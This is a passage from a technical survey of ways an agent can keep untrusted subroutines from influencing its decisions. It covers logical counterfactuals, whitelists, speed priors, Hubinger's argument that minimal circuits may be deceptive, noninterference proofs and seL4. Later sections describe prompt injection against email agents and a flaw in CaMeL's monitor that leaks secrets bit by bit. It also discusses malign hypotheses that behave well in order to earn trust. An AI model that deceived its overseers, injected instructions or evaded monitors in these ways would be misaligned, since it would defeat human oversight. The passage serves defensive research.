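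The correlation does matter when the agent works out what its action will bring about. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent uses the slot for a prediction of the other's action, and holds that prediction fixed while comparing its own options. Defecting looks better by 1 whatever the prediction is, so both defect and get 1. If each had recognised that their actions must match, both would have cooperated and got 2. This is the same mistake as in Newcomb's problem. Varying the slot while holding everything else fixed shows whether the subroutine can control the decision, but not what else the decision determines, such as the other agent's action.

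The copy does not have to be exact. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating yields 1.6 on average and defecting yields 1.4. The agent can easily use this correlation because the problem states it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory general method for finding such correlations between programs that reason similarly but do not refer to each other.

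Shared reasoning also limits the protection that noninterference provides. If R has a flaw that makes it accept some bad argument in x, the agent and the subroutine will both accept that argument, so ignoring the subroutine does not protect the agent from it.

### Does influence depend on who is judging it?

Martín Soto's series of posts *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness* gives a definition that covers these cases. A decision procedure *updates* on a fact if the fact is computationally upstream of its actions. Soto treats this as equivalent to saying that some of the actions would be different if the fact were different. R's recommendation on x is upstream of the agent's action in this sense, even though the agent ignores the subroutine that calculates it. A's guess about B's demand is also upstream of A's action, so a commitment not to update on B's demand would rule out the guess as well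 as the simulation.

The two versions of the definition might give different results for P2, since P2 reads s before it acts but would act the same way whatever s was. The version about different actions agrees with noninterference here and seems better. But it brings back the original difficulty, because it depends on what would be different if R recommended something it does not recommend.

Soto also claims that any judgment about which computations are upstream of which is relative to an observer. The argument appears to be in the next post in the series, where the example is whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if the second digit of pi were 9. An agent that has seen a proof connecting the two will give one answer, while an agent that has not may fall back on a probability of one half, and neither can check its answer. Agents judge such questions by rules of thumb, keeping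 those that have predicted actual mathematics well. Soto argues that two sets of rules can predict actual mathematics equally well and still disagree about what would have followed from something false.

Two observers are predicting the outputs of two programs, F and G, that nobody has run yet. They agree that F will probably return 1, and that if it does, G has a 90 per cent chance of returning 1. If F returns 0, the first observer gives G a 10 per cent chance of returning 1, while the second still gives it 90 per cent. The first therefore thinks that G depends heavily on F, and the second thinks that it does not depend on F at all. Both programs then return 1. The observers predicted this equally well, so the result does not favour either view of the dependence.

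The disagreement can have practical consequences. In one of Soto's examples, Alice considers a commitment that would help her cooperate with Bob, but her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would react badly, so she does not make it. Bob believes that he would have reciprocated, but without the commitment, neither belief is tested. Agents could test some of these beliefs by occasionally acting at random, but this is wasteful and may also disrupt cooperation that already works. Soto is mildly optimistic that very capable agents would end up with similar enough rules, but estimates a 20 per cent chance that they would fail to coordinate for this reason even if coordination were their only aim.

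The argument is fairly convincing about logical counterfactuals, though it does not prove that a better theory is impossible. Predicting actual mathematics constrains the rules somewhat, because an agent applies the same rules before it knows which case is real. Some cases are also easy, such as when two observers know that F and G have the same code and can both prove that F and G have matching outputs. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* describes a more radical position, counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On that view, there is no fact for the two observers of F and G to disagree about.

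However, Soto's claim is too broad when applied to every kind of computational dependence. Anyone can test whether P3's action changes with s by running P3 once with a 0 in the slot and once with a 1, and everyone will get the same result, whatever rules of thumb they use.

People can choose where to put the slot. Suppose the subroutine that supplies s to P3 always returns 1. An optimizing compiler might replace the subroutine and P3 together with the single instruction "return B". The new program acts exactly as the old one did, but it has no subroutine and no s, so there is no longer any influence to test for. Noninterference is therefore relative to how somebody has divided the program into parts. Observers who agree on the division can still agree on whether the procedure satisfies noninterference, even if they have quite different views about logical counterfactuals.

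## Can the agent use only computations on an approved list?

A whitelist can restrict which computations the agent runs, or only which ones may influence its decision. In the earlier example, A and B divide ten dollars, and B has committed to demanding nine. Suppose no simulation of B is on A's list. If the list restricts what A runs, A never simulates B. If it restricts only what may influence A's decision, A can simulate B but must make the same demand whatever the simulation returns.

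Controlling which programs run is stricter than controlling which ones the agent heeds. A program that never runs cannot delay the agent, leave traces in the machine, or do any harm that consists simply in its running. An agent that controls only what it heeds can run anything, but it needs noninterference for every unapproved program it runs, and people dispute whether it is ever worth running a program just to ignore it. The agent must also decide whether to heed an answer before looking at it. If A heeds the simulation only when B demands five dollars or less, A's action already depends on the answer.

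A finite blacklist of programs gives very little protection because it approves everything not on it. If you add a do-nothing instruction to a banned simulation of B, you get a new program with the same output, and there are infinitely many such variants. A whitelist rejects them all, along with harmless variants of the programs it approves. Banning programs for what they do instead of how they are written would be better, but by Rice's theorem no test can do this correctly for every program.

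### Lists of facts to ignore

A may use B's reputation to guess what B will demand. A list of programs does not cover this guess, but Soto's commitments not to update do. Soto treats each commitment as a set of facts to ignore.

Suppose A might learn three facts: what B will demand (p), how much money there is to divide (q), and whether B can observe A's reasoning (r). A can commit to ignoring any combination of these, which gives eight possible commitments. If A ignores none, it updates on everything. If it ignores all three, it has to make the same demand in every case, even if there are only four dollars to divide. Ignoring p alone leaves A more responsive than ignoring both p and q. But ignoring p alone and ignoring q alone can't be ranked this way, because each lets A use a fact that the other ignores. The eight commitments form a kind of partial ordering called a lattice.

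If there are infinitely many facts, an agent with a blacklist commits to ignoring a finite set of them and taking the rest into account. An agent with a whitelist commits to taking only a finite set into account, so the set it ignores is cofinite, meaning that it contains all but finitely many facts.

An agent might want to heed every fact about arithmetic and ignore every fact about other agents' commitments. There are infinitely many facts of both kinds, so the agent can't list either. It needs a program that takes a fact and returns "heed" or "ignore", but some sets of facts have no such program. Suppose we number the facts and the programs, then form a set that contains the nth fact exactly when the nth program doesn't return "heed" for it. The nth program is wrong about the nth fact, so no program tests for membership in this set.

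An agent can also infer one fact from others. Suppose A ignores what B will demand but considers whether a demand of five dollars would succeed. A learns that five would fail, and can then check four, three and two until it has worked out B's demand without consulting p. Soto discusses requiring the facts to be independent, so that none can be inferred from any group of the others, but doubts that this is possible in realistic situations and expects that the resulting facts would be strange and complex.

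Even choosing a test can give the agent information it would rather ignore, because the agent can learn from how the test treats a fact. If A studies a proposed test and finds a special rule for opponents who have committed to demanding nine, A has a good hint that B has done so. In Soto's account, the agent decides at each step whether to think more about a test or commit to it. If it commits early, it has only partly worked out how the test behaves. Soto regards this as normal, since people often trust a way of deliberating before they know all its results, but warns against committing while knowing too little.

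A simple test is easy to predict but crude. One of Soto's examples rejects any information that contains the word "Dare", so it would let through the same threat worded differently. A much cleverer test could run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each piece of information. The copy would recognise a threat however it was phrased, but it would have to read the threat to do so. A threat that works on the agent could therefore work on the copy, even if the copy then chose not to pass it on. The copy's verdicts would also give the agent some information. Soto doubts that more formal work on the lattice would do much to show which commitments an agent should make.

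### Approving only what is certainly safe

A test for approving programs can be useful even if it rejects some safe ones, as long as it never approves an unsafe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such a test for a moral problem in *Nonperson predicate* (2015). An AI that models people very accurately might run models that are themselves people, and then discard them. The test returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know". It may return "Don't know" for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. Its designers would need only enough understanding of consciousness to recognise some things that lack it, not a full theory. A similar test might protect an agent from daemons by approving only programs that definitely contain no reasoner with goals of its own.

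Such tests are easy to combine. If one clears arithmetic and another clears weather models, the agent can run anything that either of them clears. But the agent then relies on both tests being correct. Suppose it has fifty tests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake. The chance that at least one test contains such a mistake is about 40 per cent.

A program can be harmful even if every computation it is built from is harmless on its own. A NAND gate, which returns 0 only when both its inputs are 1, is about as harmless as a computation can be, but enough of them wired together could simulate a civilisation.

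A cautious test rejects some useful computations. Yudkowsky gives the extreme case: "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". This rule never approves a computation that is a person, but nobody could build a capable AI using only what it approves.

Restricting a predictor to approved hypotheses also weakens its guarantee on total loss, which holds only relative to hypotheses in the mixture. Suppose a 200-bit program predicts every observation correctly, but the test returns "Don't know" for it, and the best approved hypothesis gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9. With the 200-bit program in its mixture, the predictor would lose at most about 200 bits in total. Without it, if the predictor does no better than the best approved hypothesis, it loses about 0.15 bits per observation, so its total loss passes 200 bits after some 1,300 observations and keeps growing.

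The agent can reject a hypothesis without concluding that it is false. It could reason about the hypothesis in outline without running it, but that reasoning is also a computation and needs the same approval.

Yudkowsky expects that a search for accurate models of people will tend to find loopholes in any test. Suppose the test wrongly clears one dangerous program for every million programs it examines. A search through a billion programs will then include about a thousand dangerous ones that passed. If these predict better than the safe programs, the search will favour them, and the program it selects may well be dangerous.

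### Approving the cheapest program

The test would be easier to write if dangerous programs shared a measurable feature. One candidate is wasted computation, because Christiano suspects that a search purely for efficiency would produce no daemons.

*Open question* makes this more precise using boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. Suppose a daemon uses 1,000 gates to predict the weather and another 200 to decide whether to predict it honestly. In every test, it decides that it should. Replacing the 200 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions and can't decide to stop predicting well, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit.

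Christiano offers this as an intuition and explains why it is hard to prove. Nobody has defined a daemon precisely enough for a theorem. The prediction and the scheming may also share gates in a very tangled way. In an extreme case, cryptography obscures how the circuit works, and no efficient procedure can turn it into the smaller one. A proof might still show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to find it, but most obvious strategies fail.

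Christiano's intuition also has exceptions that don't involve obscured circuits. If the task is to predict an adversary, the smallest circuit may have to contain one. The intuition also covers only daemons that perform the task as a means to some other end, and a part can pursue the wrong goal without any such wasteful reasoning. For example, people eat because they enjoy food, not because they have calculated that eating helps them reproduce. Skipping the calculation saves effort, so a penalty on computation would favour creatures that pursue food directly, and these will continue to do so in places where it no longer helps them reproduce.

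An agent would also struggle to apply the criterion. Suppose it has a circuit of 21 NAND gates with ten inputs and wants to be sure that no 20-gate circuit computes the same function. If it adds gates one at a time and each gate can read any two earlier wires, there are about 10^44 ways to build a 20-gate circuit. Many of these are equivalent, and a clever search would skip most of them, but useful circuits are much larger.

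### When the cheapest method is a search

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit could be deceptive after all. He assumes that for some set of tasks, perhaps ones like classifying an image with the help of training examples, the smallest circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. He also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

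Hubinger then combines the tasks into one. A random draw at the start decides which of the original tasks the circuit is given. The circuit can identify the task, and its actions cannot switch it to another. Its expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the original tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the combined task is also the smallest that reaches that average on the originals. The smallest circuit for this single task therefore sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

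This is possible because the search that uses the least computation need not find the policy that uses the least. Suppose a circuit has enough gates to test every program of up to 50 bits for 1,000 steps. On one task, the honest program takes 60 bits and 400 steps, while a deceptive one takes 50 bits and 700 steps. The circuit finds the deceptive program, whose 300 extra steps require no extra gates because the circuit already has enough to run each program for 1,000 steps. To find the honest program, the circuit would have to test programs of up to 60 bits, and there are about a thousand times as many of those.

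A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption about search, or anything specific to deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set of one. On this reading, the proof shows two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made more general, but said the details about search give a plausible reason to think its assumptions hold.

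Another commenter doubted that search is ever the most efficient method. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the program directly, the commenter argued, but the smallest circuit could contain the finished policy or a table of answers. Hubinger expects a table to be larger than a learner once there are enough tasks. If a learner takes a million gates and a table takes 100 gates per task, for example, the learner is smaller for any set of more than 10,000 tasks. His own example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where a general method of moving downhill seems hard to beat. The commenter granted that a table would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to combine good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

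Neither argument proves anything about a realistic set of tasks. But an agent that treats small size as proof of safety needs every small computation to be safe, so Hubinger's argument is a serious problem for this kind of whitelist even if its assumptions rarely hold.

Hubinger notes that the counterexample might fail if the smallest circuit itself had an incentive to search only for smallest circuits. Creating this incentive is called *forwarding* the guarantee, and how to do it is an open problem. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reviews several attempts. One replaced general circuits with trees, in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate, but trees were too limited for interesting problems.

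The review also reports Paul Colognese's argument that it is better to penalise a program's average running time than its maximum. If a program may use up to 1,000 steps on any input, and an easy input needs only 50, it has 950 steps left for scheming. A penalty on the average discourages using them. But scheming for 1,000 extra steps on one input in a million adds only a thousandth of a step to the average. Checking on every input whether to scheme probably adds more.

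### Weighting hypotheses by speed

An agent can weight hypotheses by a speed prior instead of approving only the program that needs the least computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the original version, postulates in *The New AI* that everything no method can compute within time t should have a total prior probability at most inversely proportional to t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which a program of n bits that takes t steps to produce the observations has weight

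2^-n / t.

Doubling a hypothesis's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its program does. The hostile 90-bit hypothesis that earlier led the true 100-bit one by 1,024 to 1 now keeps its lead only if it takes less than 1,024 times as many steps. If the true hypothesis takes a million steps and the hostile one takes 10^18 because it simulates a whole universe, the true one leads by about a billion to one.

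Schmidhuber's original version favors short programs more strongly. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a program of length n and running time t a weight of 2^-2n / t, so length counts twice. The hostile hypothesis could then be roughly a million times as slow as the true one and still have the same weight.

The comparison can also change as observations accumulate. Suppose the true hypothesis takes k steps to produce k observations and the hostile one takes k². With the 2^-n / t weights, the two have equal weight after 1,024 observations, and after a million the true one has nearly a thousand times the weight of the hostile one. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that if one program produces the sequence, programs whose running time grows faster than that program's contribute a share of the weight that shrinks towards zero.

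The guarantee on total loss is weaker than Solomonoff's. By the same reasoning as before, the mixture loses at most n + log₂ t bits on a sequence that an n-bit program generates in t steps. If a 100-bit program takes k² steps to produce k observations, the limit is about 140 bits after a million observations and rises by 2 bits each time the number of observations doubles, so the mixture could still make a decisive error without exceeding it.

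Computing a speed prior is very slow. Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm computes either Schmidhuber's version or their own in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of observations. They give an exponential upper limit on the time for Schmidhuber's version and a doubly exponential one for their own, though both are easier to compute for sequences that a fast program generates.

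A speed prior also doesn't stop untrusted programs from running. Schmidhuber's version uses a procedure that, in phase i, runs each program of up to i bits for 2^(i−n) steps, where n is the program's length. In phase 20, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so a speed prior only limits how much weight the agent gives each program.

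In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor argues that a hostile hypothesis may not be slow, because it can use abstract reasoning to estimate how likely it is that Earth is in an alien zoo, instead of simulating a galaxy full of zoo Earths. This reasoning can be short as well as fast. A commenter could not see how anyone could work out what the aliens wanted to say without simulating them, or why an Earth under alien control would ever get more weight than one without aliens. The commenter suggested that perhaps the many possible zoos outweigh the real Earth only when taken together.

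With the figures above, a reasoner 10 bits shorter than the true hypothesis could take a hundred times as long to run and still lead by about ten to one, which would give it considerable time for abstract thought. But Taylor does not construct such a reasoner, and one that predicted the agent's observations as well as the true hypothesis might not be short.

A much harsher penalty on computation might work better. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same learned numbers at many points in a computation, much as a loop repeats the same instructions. Without it, each step needs its own numbers, and training has to get them all right, which heavily penalizes extra reasoning. But Christiano points out that almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by sharing weights.

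### Approving a subject

An agent could instead approve computations by subject. A hypothesis that contains information about boilers but none about other agents could not easily compute who might benefit from an explosion.

*Censoring out-of-domain representations* sketches a way to do this in a neural network. Additional networks try to extract forbidden information from the main network's internal states, and training changes the main network so that they fail. Since the system may need some information about the outside world, training removes only what goes beyond a simple model of that world that people already consider safe. One suggested use is an AI that does engineering inside a sealed box and learns nothing about the outside world, including its own hardware, beyond what the simple model contains.

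A commenter objected that the additional networks need a very specific definition of what is forbidden, because otherwise the system will settle on the best solution that does not trigger them, which is the usual weakness of a blacklist. Another participant agreed that the method would not be robust for extremely capable systems, because it discourages learning about the outside world without preventing it.

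A third suggestion was a whitelist that censors everything the system knows except what is relevant to an approved subject. Somebody would have to define the subject with a set of data, and it may be hard to tell in advance whether the data cover too much or too little. Researchers could run a small experiment on a system that has learned to translate between English and French and between French and German. Such systems can often also translate between English and German, so the researchers could try to block that ability and leave the other two intact.

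Even a well-defined subject may exclude something the agent needs. If the pressure in the boiler depends on whether a tired operator remembers to check a gauge, a hypothesis that doesn't model people will sometimes fail to predict dangerous pressure.

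## Can it be proved that a subroutine does not influence the decision?

To ignore the answer of a subroutine it runs, an agent needs a decision procedure D such that D(x, s) = D(x, s′) for every input x and every pair of answers s and s′. Testing cannot establish this. If x is 100 bits long, it has about 10^30 possible values, and a procedure that follows the subroutine on only one of them will almost certainly pass any feasible test. A proof can cover every case at once because it works from the text of the procedure.

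The proof is about D alone, so it does not require understanding the subroutine. It holds even if the subroutine is hostile or clever, as long as the subroutine can affect the decision only through the slot. This makes noninterference attractive for programs that an agent found by search and cannot read.

### Labels on variables

In the 1970s, Dorothy Denning devised a check for information flow that is simple enough to build into a compiler. It gives every variable in a program a security class. Two classes, trusted and untrusted, are enough here. Information may flow from trusted variables to untrusted ones, but not the other way. The slot s is untrusted, and the variable that holds the agent's action is trusted.

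Copying s straight into the action is an *explicit flow*. An *implicit flow* goes through a branch:

if s = 1 then action := B else action := A

No instruction here copies s, but anyone who sees the action can work out what s was. The check therefore forbids a program from setting a trusted variable using an expression that contains an untrusted one, or inside a branch or loop whose condition depends on an untrusted one.

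Some flows are harder to spot. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a program that starts with a row of zeros, puts a 1 at position s, then searches the row and outputs the position of the 1. To catch this flow, the check has to treat the whole row as untrusted once s determines where the 1 goes.

Denning supported these rules with intuitive arguments. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) turned them into a type system, like the ones that stop programmers from adding a number to a word. It proved that if a program passes the type checks, changing the starting values of its untrusted variables does not change the final values of its trusted variables, provided the program finishes.

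The proof follows two runs that start with the same trusted values and different untrusted ones. An instruction that sets a trusted variable uses only trusted variables, which agree in the two runs, so the new value is the same in both. An instruction that sets an untrusted variable changes no trusted variable. Both runs take the same path at a branch with a trusted condition. They may take different paths at a branch with an untrusted condition, but neither path can set a trusted variable. The trusted variables therefore agree after every step, including the last.

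The theorem also let Volpano and colleagues safely relax the rules in one place. They allow an untrusted branch to create a temporary trusted variable. This is harmless, even though it looks like a forbidden flow, because the variable disappears when the branch ends and nothing inside the branch can copy its value to a trusted variable that survives.

Of the four small procedures described earlier, P1 passes and P3 fails. P2 also fails, even though it returns A on both branches, because it sets the action inside a branch on s, and the rules reject this regardless of what the branches do. The rules would also reject a program that copies s into the action and immediately overwrites it with A.

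P4, which waits s seconds before returning A, passes if the programmer writes the wait as a loop that counts down an untrusted counter. A procedure that loops forever when s is 1 and otherwise returns A also passes. The theorem therefore applies only to runs that finish. Runs that never finish matter for an agent with a boiler, because the valve stays shut if the agent never decides.

### Comparing two runs

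Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, work more directly from the definition of noninterference. Their method combines two copies of the procedure into one program, one after the other, with the variables in the second copy renamed so that the copies do not affect each other. Both copies get the same x, but one has s in its slot and the other has s′. The proof must then show that the combined program always ends with two equal actions. This turns a question about pairs of runs into a question about a single program, which ordinary methods of program proof can handle.

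With P2, the combined program ends with A and A whatever the slots contain, so P2 passes. With P3, putting 0 in one slot and 1 in the other gives A and B, which is a counterexample.

Self-composition is sound and complete, meaning that a procedure meets its condition exactly when it satisfies noninterference. But somebody has to prove that the condition holds, which can require mathematical reasoning. Suppose a procedure returns A if s × (s + 1) is even and B otherwise. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the procedure always returns A. The labels reject this procedure, but self-composition can accept it once somebody proves that the product is always even.

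Suppose the procedure returns B if s is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and A otherwise. This procedure satisfies noninterference if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture has remained unproved since 1742.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to noninterference, since P1 has it and P3 does not.

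No algorithm can decide for every procedure whether it satisfies noninterference. Given any program M, one can build a procedure that runs M for s steps, then returns B if M has finished and A if it has not. If M never finishes, the procedure returns A for every s and satisfies noninterference. If M finishes at step 5,000, the action changes from A to B when s goes from 4,999 to 5,000, violating noninterference. An algorithm that decided noninterference could therefore decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The procedure built from M always finishes, so noninterference is undecidable even for procedures that always finish.

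The theorem still allows proofs in many cases. If x and s have a fixed size and the procedure always finishes, one can in principle try every case. This takes about a million runs if x and s total 20 bits, but with 300 bits there are more cases than atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem also allows a cautious test of the kind Yudkowsky proposed for people. A test based on Denning's labels rejects some safe procedures, such as P2, but never passes one whose action the subroutine can change.

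The agent's designers also choose D, so they need only one useful procedure that they can prove something about, not a method that works for all programs. If a procedure such as P2 fails the check, they can delete the pointless branch and get P1. They cannot simplify a program found by search in this way, but they can put it behind the slot, where its text does not matter.

### A proof about a real kernel

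In practice, the subroutine and the decision procedure may share one computer's memory, and the subroutine might overwrite the action. The operating system's kernel is meant to keep programs apart. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that a working kernel called seL4 can enforce this kind of separation. It is a microkernel, which provides a few basic services and leaves the rest to other programs. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it, and a computer checked every step.

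The kernel divides the machine into partitions, and a policy specifies which partitions may send information to which others. In one example, partition 1 may send information to partition 2, but partition 2 may not send any back. An agent could put its decision procedure in partition 1 and an untrusted subroutine in partition 2, so that the subroutine can receive a question but cannot return an answer.

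In this example, the theorem means that if two possible states of the machine differ only in the contents of partition 2, and the machine runs for the same number of steps from each, partition 1 will then be the same in both. This is the noninterference equation with the whole contents of partition 2 in place of s.

Murray and colleagues assume that all the programs running on the kernel are malicious and working together, and that the attacker knows the entire system's configuration and code. The proof therefore does not depend on outsmarting the subroutine, a strategy Demski and Garrabrant warn agents against.

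The proof took a lot of work. An earlier proof, that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows, had taken about 25 person-years. Murray and colleagues then spent another 51 person-months proving the information-flow property for the abstract description and carrying it over to the code. They estimate that working on the abstract description reduced the effort by roughly a factor of ten.

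The work uncovered several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so what happens when one partition drops its reference depends on whether another partition still has one. The solution was to keep a spare copy of every shared reference where no partition could reach it, so that no partition ever drops the last one.

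The theorem also assumes that the partitions are configured correctly, that devices do not write directly to memory, and that the kernel ignores all interrupts except the timer's. The hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and some 450 lines of assembly code must be correct too. The compiler is now less of a worry, because a later overview by Klein, Andronick and colleagues includes a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code.

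The proof does not cover fine-grained timing, such as delays caused by shared caches. It also depends on an accurate model of the machine. If seL4 ran on a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears, a subroutine could leave a message in them for the next partition, and the proof might still succeed.

### An agent that plans before it reads

It is much harder to prove things about a large language model than about a small kernel, so designers of AI agents have instead tried to prove things about the program that surrounds the model. Their main concern is *prompt injection*, in which the model follows an instruction hidden in text that it was only supposed to read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the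 emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As *SPA* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into code, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts values for that code to use. The privileged model never sees those values, so a hostile email cannot make it rewrite the plan. CaMeL also labels data by source and checks the labels before sensitive actions.

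Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning on these checks halves CaMeL's success at the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Their own agent, with its protections on throughout, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. These results come from the developers of a rival design and cover one set of tasks, so they may not reflect CaMeL's performance elsewhere.

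Costa and colleagues found a smaller drop in completed tasks with FIDES, which does not fix the whole plan in advance. It stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass along without reading. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than a basic planner, and practical attacks still succeeded. With suitable checks on, it stopped every attack in the benchmark. It also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, presumably because the checks block a basic planner from many actions once it has read anything untrusted.

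An agent that never reads untrusted data can do only some tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of actions, with one fixed final response, completes it whatever the data are. A request to do everything on today's to-do list is not data independent, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues does not apply to programs that make random choices, as language models usually do, because two runs with identical inputs can end differently. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes. An agent that opens the valve with probability 0.7 whatever the subroutine returns satisfies their version of noninterference. They designed a small language and proved that every program in it, including those that generate and run new code, satisfies this version, again setting aside runs that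 never finish.

They also describe how tracking labels while a program runs can go wrong. Suppose b and c both start at 1 with trusted labels, and the program then does the following:

1. If s = 1, set b to 0.
2. If b = 1, set c to 0.
3. If c = 1, return B. Otherwise return A.

If s is 1, line 1 changes b, and the monitor marks b as untrusted. Line 2 then does nothing, so c remains 1 and trusted, and the program returns B. If s is 0, line 1 does nothing and b stays trusted. Line 2 sets c to 0, and the program returns A. The program does exactly what P3 does, but the monitor never detects an untrusted value reaching the action. Denning's check of the program's text does reject it. If b is trusted, line 1 breaks the rules. If b is untrusted, c must be untrusted too, and then line 3 breaks them.

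Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, and another outside its monitored code. Whether the monitor blocks an attempt can reveal one bit about secret data. One leaked bit would matter little, but an ordinary retry loop that the monitor does not cover lets an attacker repeat the attempt and extract the whole secret bit by bit.

All these designs protect the agent from what it reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), like the earlier work it builds on, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trusted. A daemon inside the planning model could write a hostile plan before the agent read any email.

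### When the agent proves things about itself

In the examples so far, people or separate programs prove something about a decision procedure. An agent that can rewrite itself, or hand decisions to new subroutines, might want to produce such proofs on its own, but Löb's theorem is then an obstacle.

Let T be the agent's system of logic and P any statement. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P is true".

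1. Suppose T proves L. It can then also prove that it has proved L, and these two facts together give P. So if T proves L, it also proves P.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself. If it can also prove "if T proves P, then P", it can conclude that if T proves L, then P. But that is L, so T has proved L.
3. By step 1, T proves P.

P can be "0 = 1", for example. If T could prove that any proof of "0 = 1" in T would be correct, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs have true conclusions.

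Suppose the agent wants to hand control of the valve to a subroutine that will open it only after proving in T that opening it is safe. The agent would first like to prove that if the subroutine proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe, and in that case it has little need for the subroutine. Demski and Garrabrant call the general difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

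They also show that Löb's theorem can lead an agent to a bad choice without any hostile subroutine. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what it will get from each, takes the five if it finds a proof that this is better, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five. P would then be true, because its first half is correct and its second half is a conditional whose condition is false. The agent's logic can establish that a proof of P would make P true, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

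The obstacle applies to trusting proofs in advance. An agent that has a complete proof of P can check its steps and accept P without first proving anything about T in general. So an untrusted subroutine can be arbitrarily complicated if a small, separate checker has to verify each of its proofs. In Isabelle, the program that Murray and colleagues used, a small core checks every step of a proof, and people can also export the finished proof to other, independently written checkers. If three checkers each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a given proof, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three wrongly accepted it would be one in a million.

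The checker still cannot prove that its own logic is sound, so its designers have to assume it. That assumption is reasonable if the checker is simple, stays fixed, and only confirms particular facts about particular programs. It does not help an agent that wants to replace the checker with a more capable one whose proofs it has not yet seen.

An agent can trust some proofs in advance if it reasons in a stronger system than its subroutines do. For example, set theory proves that everything provable in ordinary arithmetic is true, so an agent that uses set theory can trust any proof a subroutine finds in arithmetic. But the agent cannot use this method to approve a subroutine whose system is as strong as its own, and if each subroutine delegates to another under the same rule, each must use a weaker system than the one before it.

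### Information that the agent lets through

A useful agent normally has to act on something it was told. Hicks, Tse and colleagues call noninterference "too restrictive in practice" in *Dynamic Updating of Information-Flow Policies* (2005). Secure programming languages therefore often have a command that deliberately relaxes the rules. Releasing a secret is called *declassifying* it, and treating untrusted data as trusted is called *endorsing* it.

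Endorsement weakens the guarantee. Volpano and colleagues note that adding an endorsement command to their language would rule out their theorem, and that it seems quite difficult to say what the check would then guarantee. Garby and colleagues recover part of the guarantee by keeping trust and secrecy separate. In their language, endorsing a value does not weaken the protection of secrets, but they do not prove that the value deserved to be endorsed.

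An agent might also come to trust a subroutine gradually. Hicks and colleagues study programs whose security policy changes while they run, and prove a weaker property, noninterference between updates. After each change, the guarantee starts afresh under the new policy, regardless of how existing data got their labels. Suppose the agent starts trusting its boiler hypothesis after it has predicted accurately for a thousand days. This kind of guarantee would cover the periods before and after that change, but it would not show that the change was wise, because a malign hypothesis would have predicted accurately on those days in order to gain the agent's trust.

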